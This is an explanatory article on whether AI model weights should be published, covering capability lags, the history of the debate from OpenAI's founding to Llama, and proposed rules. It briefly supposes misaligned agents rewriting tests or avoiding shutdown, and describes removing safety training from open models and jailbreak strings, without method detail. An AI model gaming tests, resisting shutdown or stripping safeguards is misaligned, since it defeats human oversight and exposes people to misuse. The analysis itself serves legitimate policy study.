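# Open release or restriction: the disagreement in AI safety and how funders divide their money

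## What does it mean to release an AI model openly?

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding agent is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have done this with their leading models. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on their own computers and sell access to them.

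The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates, laboratory staff and donors whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its members disagree about whether developers should publish their models' weights. Some argue that publication cannot be undone and gives everyone access to dangerous abilities. Others argue that it makes safety research possible and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies and states. The community's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

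### What the weights allow

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to make the right continuation more probable. The code that does this arithmetic is fairly short, and versions of it are public. The developer spent its money on producing the weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

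Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, contains 2.8 trillion of these numbers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would make a 2.8-terabyte file, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model is harder because the whole file has to sit in fast memory, which takes a cluster of data-centre chips. Much of the network is split into 896 "experts", of which the model uses 16 at a time, as AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. This design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. Smaller models need far less of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

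A closed model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can log a request, refuse it, change the model overnight or withdraw it. None of these controls apply to someone who holds the weights. They can run the model privately, paying only for computing, and no data goes back to the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the provider of an open model cannot alter or retire a version that people depend on.

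People who have a model's weights can also study its internal workings. They can record which parts of the network respond to which inputs, or change an internal value and see how the output changes. Customers of a closed model usually see only the output. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, to make it better at a specialised job or change how it behaves. They can then share the original or an altered version with anyone.

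Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Copies are exact and easy to make, and developers cannot delete the ones on other people's machines. Taking down the original file only stops new downloads from that page.

Safeguards against harmful use are weaker once a model's weights are public, because filters, monitoring and account bans work only where the provider controls access. The model keeps its safety training, such as a learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI reports that people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

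Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives when someone who holds the weights tries to train it away. Some developers try to remove the dangerous ability itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor.

### From closed to open

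In this debate, restriction means any rule or practice that involves withholding a model's weights, delaying their publication or setting conditions on it, with a ban as the strongest form.

In the most closed case, a developer gives nobody outside the company access to a model. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. More often, the company sells access but keeps the weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring closed model in early December 2026.

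Researcher access goes a step further, with the developer letting vetted outsiders study a model's internals without publishing its weights. Government testers have a partial version of this. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran closed US models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have.

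In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's own post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A staged release can also end in open weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It kept the promise by uploading them to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). The stage was short, at most twelve days, but it gave outsiders time to test the model before anyone could download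 it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code. Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026, is the strongest American example. Licences vary, and Epoch AI classes Google's Gemma 4 as open weights with restricted use and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. A developer can sue someone who breaks a restrictive licence, but the licence cannot prevent that person from running a copy of the model.

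Open source, in the strict sense, also requires the developer to publish what others need to study and rebuild the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts code, weights and training data among the requirements. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. One exception is Apertus, the Swiss national model. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Newspapers, companies and politicians often say "open source" when they mean open weights. The difference matters to a researcher trying to trace a model's behaviour to its source, because the weights can show the behaviour without showing which data produced it.

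### Marginal risk, misuse and misalignment

Much of the argument over open weights is about marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, books and other models. Suppose an open model explains how to break into an old web server. If anyone can find the same instructions in a minute with a search engine, publishing the model adds almost no risk, even if its answer looks alarming. The added risk is large if the model can carry out the whole break-in by itself and the attacker has no other tool that can.

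The comparison depends on what is already available, and every release changes that. A company that publishes the second open model with some dangerous skill can correctly say that it has added little risk beyond the first. Ten such releases may each pass the test while the overall danger rises, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about what to compare a new model with.

The effects of open release also depend on the kind of harm. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, such as a fraudster having it write convincing letters from a bank. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims nobody gave it. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests or, in the cases that most worry the AI safety community, work to avoid being switched off. Open weights affect misuse fairly directly, since more people have the model and no provider monitors how they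 use it. They can both help and hurt with misalignment, because more outsiders can examine the model for signs of trouble, but nobody can shut down every copy if they find some.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and until they catch up, a new ability is available only behind a provider's safeguards. AISI treats this lag as time for the people who defend computer networks to prepare. Lambert, who argues in Interconnects against heavy regulation of open models, also values it as a buffer.

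In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model was about three months behind closed models on a broad measure of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

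Kimi K3 had changed expectations in July. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on another Artificial Analysis index, a composite of nine evaluations, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert revised the estimated gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Raschka later put K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out.

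K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a job they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. They also tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the top models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. The closed models also had their safeguards off, so the results show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them. Even so, models three points apart on a general index can differ greatly in a dangerous skill.

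Other estimates from 2026 measure the lag differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and averages the lag over several months, and it has a separate index for cyber skills. Mozilla used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on how long a task a model can complete. The US centre compared individual Chinese models with American ones. CAISI (2026) covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs Håvard Tveit Ihle's WeirdML benchmark, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach each score that a closed model had already reached.

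| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a broad index, 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on a broad index, January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | about 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
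| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Most estimates of the lag in general ability fall between three and six months. They vary partly because they were measured at different times. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open model appears. An average over several months is therefore usually higher than a figure from release day. The estimates also cover different models, and several of the longer ones are for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which are older and weaker than K3.

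The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, either on purpose or by failing to filter them out of their data, and the WeirdML team suspects that makers of open models do more of this. That would explain why the gap nearly doubles on tests whose questions are secret. But the gap on those tests may be overstated. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some private benchmarks because they had seen part of the material. The team still speculates that the gap in real work is wider than any benchmark shows, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

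The cyber figures are probably more useful than the general ones in the dispute over release, because they measure an ability that people fear. They show a lag of four to seven months, while AISI had measured six to 10 months for most of 2025. Raschka's count, at least, starts on the day the public could first use a closed model. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka points out, so the gap between what the leading companies have and what anyone can download may be greater than 93 days.

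## How did people worried about AI come to divide over openness?

The disagreement dates from December 2015, when a group of technology founders and researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. GPT-style language models did not exist yet, and the argument was about research papers and code rather than model weights. In the founding text in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

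### OpenAI's promise and the first objection

OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, presented openness as a safety measure. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether it would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought the greater danger was a single AI far more powerful than everything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

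Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and argued that it missed the main danger. Musk and Altman were discussing who would use a superhuman AI, while Alexander doubted that anyone could control one. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so wins any fair race. Alexander hoped the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good published his work, Dr. Amoral could download it and switch the AI on while Dr. Good was still testing.

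The argument assumes, as Alexander stated, that AI will go from feeble to superhuman within weeks or months (a "hard takeoff") and that such a system will be difficult to control. He granted that if progress were slow and control easy, who owned the AI would matter a great deal, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. But he thought governments could deal with a company that became too powerful, and that even a world run by Google would be far better than human extinction.

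Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director and one of its founders, soon conceded much of this in private. He wrote to Musk and Altman in January 2016, after Alexander's essay had reached them. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduces, Sutskever accepts that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concludes that OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI. He writes that the "Open" in its name means that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science is right for the time being, partly because it helps with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk. An early version of its public mission page said that OpenAI expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for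 keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

By then, the AI safety community was openly divided. Krakovna (2016) noted the disagreement in *Clopen AI* and called the fear of concentrated power justified. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from the same circles, objected that OpenAI was helping to create more close competitors by sharing its results, and that some of them might care less about safety.

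### Bostrom separates the short run from the long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped Alexander's essay, gave the question its first long academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He concluded that almost any increase in openness looks good in the near term. Any number of people can use the same software or idea without using it up, so free publication spreads the benefits cheaply. He was less sure about the medium term, because a company that cannot profit from its discoveries may invest less in research.

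For the long term, he considered two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls it serves the common good. Openness affects the control problem mainly by making the race closer. Suppose a control method can only be built and tested once the AI itself works, and this takes six months. A laboratory with a one-year lead can take that time and stay ahead. If everyone has the same algorithms, the lead shrinks, and a less careful rival overtakes any laboratory that pauses. The same happens if safety measures make the system slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

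On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. He did not accept that many AIs would keep one another in check, because laboratories that share code may build systems with the same flaw, and rival AIs may not act in humanity's interest. He also worried that a world with many independent powers might be unable to coordinate against a technology that favours attack over defence.

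He did see a safety benefit in letting outsiders criticise the work. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because performance gives clearer feedback. Outside critics should therefore help safety research more than they speed up the race. He favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, but was wary of openness about code and science near the end of the race.

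That seemed to allow a compromise in which a laboratory starts open and closes later, as Sutskever had proposed in his email a year earlier. But Bostrom pointed out that a promise the laboratory can withdraw does not reassure anyone that it will share the most powerful systems.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI began to restrict its releases in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote before they co-founded Anthropic, said OpenAI would withhold the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation, spam or phishing. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected others to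 reproduce the model. It meant the delay to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

The reaction split by profession. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for publicity that made the work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

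OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, which produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the final release seemed to add little. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

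The report is weaker evidence about open weights than it may seem, because OpenAI had not published the full model during the nine months it covers. The lack of misuse is therefore mostly a finding about the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Even so, the outcome led many people to remember the original warning as exaggerated.

Others were already copying the model. Two master's students published their own version and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if they could do it with no experience of language modelling, many other people could too. They also thought such models were the best way to detect machine-written text.

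Connor Leahy, then a student in Germany, trained a copy of GPT-2 in about 200 hours of his own time, on computing power donated by Google. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he would publish it on 1 July, and asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him otherwise. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong named after his later post, records what happened. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff softened his views but did not change his plan. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then convinced him not to publish, arguing that someone would eventually build a dangerous model and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy cancelled the release on 13 June, though he still stood by most of his original case. His copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version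 of GPT-2, which anyone could already download, so his decision set an example but did not keep a dangerous model from the public.

### Computing power changes the argument

The early objectors had pictured advanced AI as a clever algorithm. If intelligence depends on a method that fits in a short file, a single leak gives it to everyone, and the careful laboratory immediately loses its lead. Alexander's 2015 essay mentioned scale but treated it as trivial to increase. He suggested that once researchers had found a few basic principles, they might reach human-level intelligence by raising the number of simulated neurons in a line of code, and superintelligence by adding another zero to that number.

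In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws" showing that a language model's error falls predictably as its size, its training data and the computation used for training grow. When they divided the computation well between size and data, the error was proportional to the computation raised to the power of about −0.05, so each cut of about 11% in the error took ten times as much computation. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, used much the same design as GPT-2 but had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many. OpenAI kept those weights private and sold access to the model.

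Alexander revisited his objection in a 2026 footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan because they did not yet know about computing power, training or scaling, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. He says anyone with an open model could then have become their own leading laboratory, whereas now they can use the model but not improve on it, which he finds less frightening.

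Some people had made this point much earlier. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander's essay by pointing to how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. Bostrom had left open whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, and noted that if everyone had the same algorithms, the remaining advantages would be computing power and data.

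Alexander's correction weakens the argument about racing more than the argument about misuse. Someone who downloads a model still needs a large cluster of chips to train its successor, but a criminal can use the model without training a new one. A rival company with its own chips can still learn from published methods. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, one volunteer group's largest model would have arrived about two months sooner, and a comparable model from Meta about two weeks sooner.

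The discovery also complicated OpenAI's founding hope. Musk had wanted to spread power by making AI widely available, but publishing an algorithm does little for people who cannot afford to train a model with it. Anyone who wanted outsiders to have a large model now had to give them the trained weights.

### EleutherAI's safety case for release

The volunteer group was EleutherAI, which Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. It began half as a joke, according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*. The group released models of up to 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, one of 6 billion that June and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Each was for a time among the largest language models anyone could download, though GPT-NeoX-20B was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

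EleutherAI's members gave safety as a reason for publishing. *Why Release a Large Language Model* says AI safety may be the most important problem to work on. It argues that some safety research, especially on models' internal workings, needs direct access to large models because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 had been around for a while without catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted researchers to do this research before more dangerous models arrived.

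The group also thought secrecy had already failed. By its estimate, OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that simply scaling up a known design worked. Any well-funded organisation could now do the same, and several had. EleutherAI expected a very small share of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought those actors could get such models anyway. On disinformation, it compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with doctored images by studying them, without banning the software.

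This argument applies only to reproducing what others have already built, as EleutherAI acknowledged. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what the model might do. The argument is weaker in assuming that the most dangerous people are also well funded. A lone attacker with little money gains far more from a free download than a state does.

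Some of EleutherAI's founders had motives other than safety. Biderman, who now leads it, said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's secrecy stifled innovation and research into the limits and biases of such models. EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and later received a grant from Open Philanthropy to study how models work internally. It now has 15 staff. It says that decisions about AI should not be left to the employees of a few companies, and it wants independent researchers to be able to study powerful models. It also develops safeguards meant to keep working after someone fine-tunes an open model.

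### Leahy turns towards restriction

Leahy left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company that he co-founded in March 2022. Conjecture kept its work private by default and decided case by case what to publish. Leahy said that researchers trying to make a model safer might stumble on a trick that made models several times more efficient, and that nobody could take the trick back once it was public. He also expected dangerous AI soon, and said that even a 30% chance of it within five years was enough to plan around.

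He denied having changed his mind. He wrote that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything and that, under his leadership, it had delayed or withheld some discoveries. His account fits what the group wrote in 2021, but his emphasis had clearly changed. In 2021 he defended releasing models that lagged behind the best. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He has since worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

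### Meta's Llama models bring the dispute into the street

Until 2023, the largest companies had mostly kept their strongest language models to themselves. In February of that year Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta sent copies of the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, but any one of them could make the files public. About a week later someone posted the weights as a public download on the message board 4chan.

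In July Meta deliberately published Llama 2. Almost anyone could download it and use it commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The chat versions had safety training, which others soon removed. That autumn, researchers at SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, cheaply altered the largest Llama 2 model until it would answer questions about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Their colleague Jeff Kaufman liked much of the study but thought it was unclear what it was meant to show (*Public Weights?*, 2023). Removing the safeguards shows that they were weak, but it does not establish the marginal risk of releasing the model.

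On 29 September 2023 the activist Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco against what the organisers called "irreversible proliferation". They wanted the company to stop publishing model weights before it released a more capable model. The same month, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a long paper on the risks of releasing highly capable models.

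Defenders of open release replied that secrecy was a danger too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued all year that open models were safer because many more people could examine and improve them. On 31 October, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit, Mozilla published a joint statement that LeCun and many academics signed. The signatories accepted that people could misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. In February 2024 the dispute reached the California legislature with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models.

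## Why do some of them want to restrict release?

The case for restriction has mostly concerned models more capable than those already public. A developer cannot take back published weights or prevent users from removing the safeguards, so it has to assume that everyone can use all of the model's capabilities. Each generation of models can do more than the last, so at some level of ability the expected harm of publishing will exceed the benefit. Developers should stop publishing before they reach that level.

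### The argument as an inequality

Publishing a model does more harm than good if

*p × L > B*

where *p* is how much publication raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if one happens, and *B* is the yearly benefit that people can get only from public weights.

The dispute is mostly about *p* and *B*. Supporters of restriction expect *p* to rise as models take over more of an attacker's work. Supporters of open release reply that *p* stays small because few people want to cause mass death and most who try fail. They also think *B* is larger than it looks, because it includes safety research and protection against a few companies holding all the power.

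*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post from shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, roughly estimates the harm from publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author guesses that it would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The author estimates about 100,000, which implies a rise nearer 0.3 points or a deadlier disease. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that costs $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the author doubts that the ordinary benefits of public weights are worth as much.

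Yet the author concludes that publishing would probably do more good than harm. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects open models to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and alerting the public. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 80,000 would save as many expected lives as a year of those pandemics would kill. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people who agree on the number of deaths can still disagree about whether to publish. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly on much smaller ones, which would make *B* smaller for the largest models.

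Even this author thinks release will probably become harmful at some point, and suggests two thresholds: when models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or when they can copy themselves and survive without human help. The author is less certain about a third threshold, when models significantly speed up research into new biological weapons.

The inequality leaves out that a developer can't take back a published model and has to decide whether to publish before it knows *p*. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing does a net harm of 50 a year. On average, publishing immediately gains 4 a year, or 40 over ten years. If the developer instead sells access for the first year, learns which case is true, and publishes only if the model is harmless,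 the expected gain from publishing over the remaining nine years is 81. Waiting is worth less if the year reveals little or if another company publishes a similar model in the meantime.

### The 2023 case for caution

The Centre for the Governance of AI made the argument at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023), which used "open-source" loosely to mean open weights. Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing had so far done more good than harm. But they expected that some models in the near future might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they argued that developers should not publish those models, "at least initially".

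In a footnote, the paper says that it does not claim existing models are already too risky and that it makes no prediction about the next generation. But elsewhere it says it is prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. Both passages support preparing early, but neither justifies opposing the release of a particular model from 2023.

Much of their case was that a finished model is cheap and easy to misuse. They estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train its largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Researchers had also used open models to find strings of characters that made closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic obey harmful requests, so publishing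 one model could weaken the safeguards on others.

Kim (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Problem* that training a model to refuse does not solve this, because the model learns not to use what it knows but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* warns that further training can weaken even a safeguard built into the weights.

Fixing a model after its open release is also a problem. A software update usually helps the person who installs it, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

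Seger and colleagues also argued that *B* is smaller than it seems, because developers can provide many of the benefits in other ways, such as staging the release, giving researchers access, or paying people who report flaws. The paper acknowledges that these methods have shortcomings. For instance, a company that grants researcher access can steer what outsiders study by choosing what they may see.

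The paper's main weakness as a guide to action is that it sets no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. It recommends a thorough risk assessment before each release but leaves the threshold to later work. Critics have also disputed the biological evidence that it and similar papers cited.

### Mowshowitz and the price of publishing

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the case more bluntly in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that anyone can remove a published model's restrictions, so no precaution by the developer can make it safe to publish a sufficiently capable model. He accepts that someone might still think a release is worth the danger, and admits that models have had to become more capable than he expected before this mattered.

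He gives the example of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026 that would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Nobody can build such a switch for a model whose weights are public, and the bill covers only models that companies host.

The claim that "nothing can fix this" is about the future as well as the present. Early experiments with removing dangerous material from training data suggest the claim may be too strong for some kinds of knowledge. It is more convincing for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

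His estimates for individual models are much milder than the heading. In *On Kimi K3*, written in July 2026 before Moonshot published the weights, he gave about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it was a rather serious mistake. He expected a modest rise in ordinary trouble. He was more worried about an open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and expected one by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor reached that level on three simulated networks.

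Mowshowitz also thinks people who value freedom should be wary of publication, because withholding dangerous models would leave people freer. If the models are on everyone's computers, a government that wants to prevent attacks has to watch the people who might use them. He expects "some portion of a panopticon" in the best case and an authoritarian state in the worst.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post by someone who generally supports open source, makes a similar argument. The author finds no proposal for dealing with dangerous open models other than something like global surveillance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, had suggested to the author that governments with far more capable closed AI would probably discover terrorists who used an open model. The author doubts that this protection would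 arrive in time, since models were already starting to help with biological weapons and no such superintelligent AI existed. One country would also struggle to monitor the whole world.

The surveillance argument depends on restriction being less intrusive than what it replaces, and watching a few dozen companies with large computing clusters is certainly less intrusive than watching everyone who can run a model. But as training gets cheaper, more groups become able to do it. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that an equally powerful model could cost $450,000 by September 2022. Restriction therefore gains time, which is useful only if people use it to build defences.

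In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander would rather wait for a small disaster, because he expects governments to act quickly after one. He reasons that AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the early attacks will serve as a warning. He concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack first. Another problem with his plan is that a ban after a disaster can stop the next model but can't recall the one that caused the disaster.

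### Four kinds of rule

People who favour some restriction propose quite different rules. One is a ban on publishing any model above a set level of danger. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy for regulators to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger when a smaller model can later do the same things. A threshold based on ability would reflect danger more closely, but someone would have to test what each model can do.

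Mandatory testing postpones the decision on release until the results are in. Anthropic supports it for capable models, both open and closed, and said in July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban. Testers of an open model have to consider how other people could modify it. Seger and colleagues want testers to be able to fine-tune the model before release, as an attacker would afterwards. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, proposes testing how well a model's refusals survive "abliteration", a technique for removing them from the weights. It also proposes duties for companies that run open models for customers. Those duties would not apply to someone who runs a model on their own machines, and testing restricts release only if a bad result can stop it.

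Licensing would require developers to get permission first. A regulator could refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, although withdrawing it would not affect weights already published. The FRONTIER Act, another 2026 bill, includes a licensing scheme. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, says the full scheme covers only companies with very large revenues and AI spending.

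Liability lets developers decide whether to release a model but makes them pay for harm they could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. A pandemic could cost far more than a developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make the developer careful enough. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to examine the model before setting a premium. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and a court may struggle to blame a developer when a criminal altered the model and carried out the attack. Seger and colleagues see liability as an addition to regulation, partly because courts can enforce it only after a release.

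Mowshowitz argues that no law can both address catastrophic risk and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model. Even people who want only testing therefore meet resistance, because a test that can stop a release is a restriction, however rarely a model fails it.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can download the models too. Publishing often helps them in ordinary software, where outsiders find flaws, programmers fix them and automatic updates deliver the fixes. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, say this benefit depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway and can put it to use, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing will favour attackers more as AI models become more capable.

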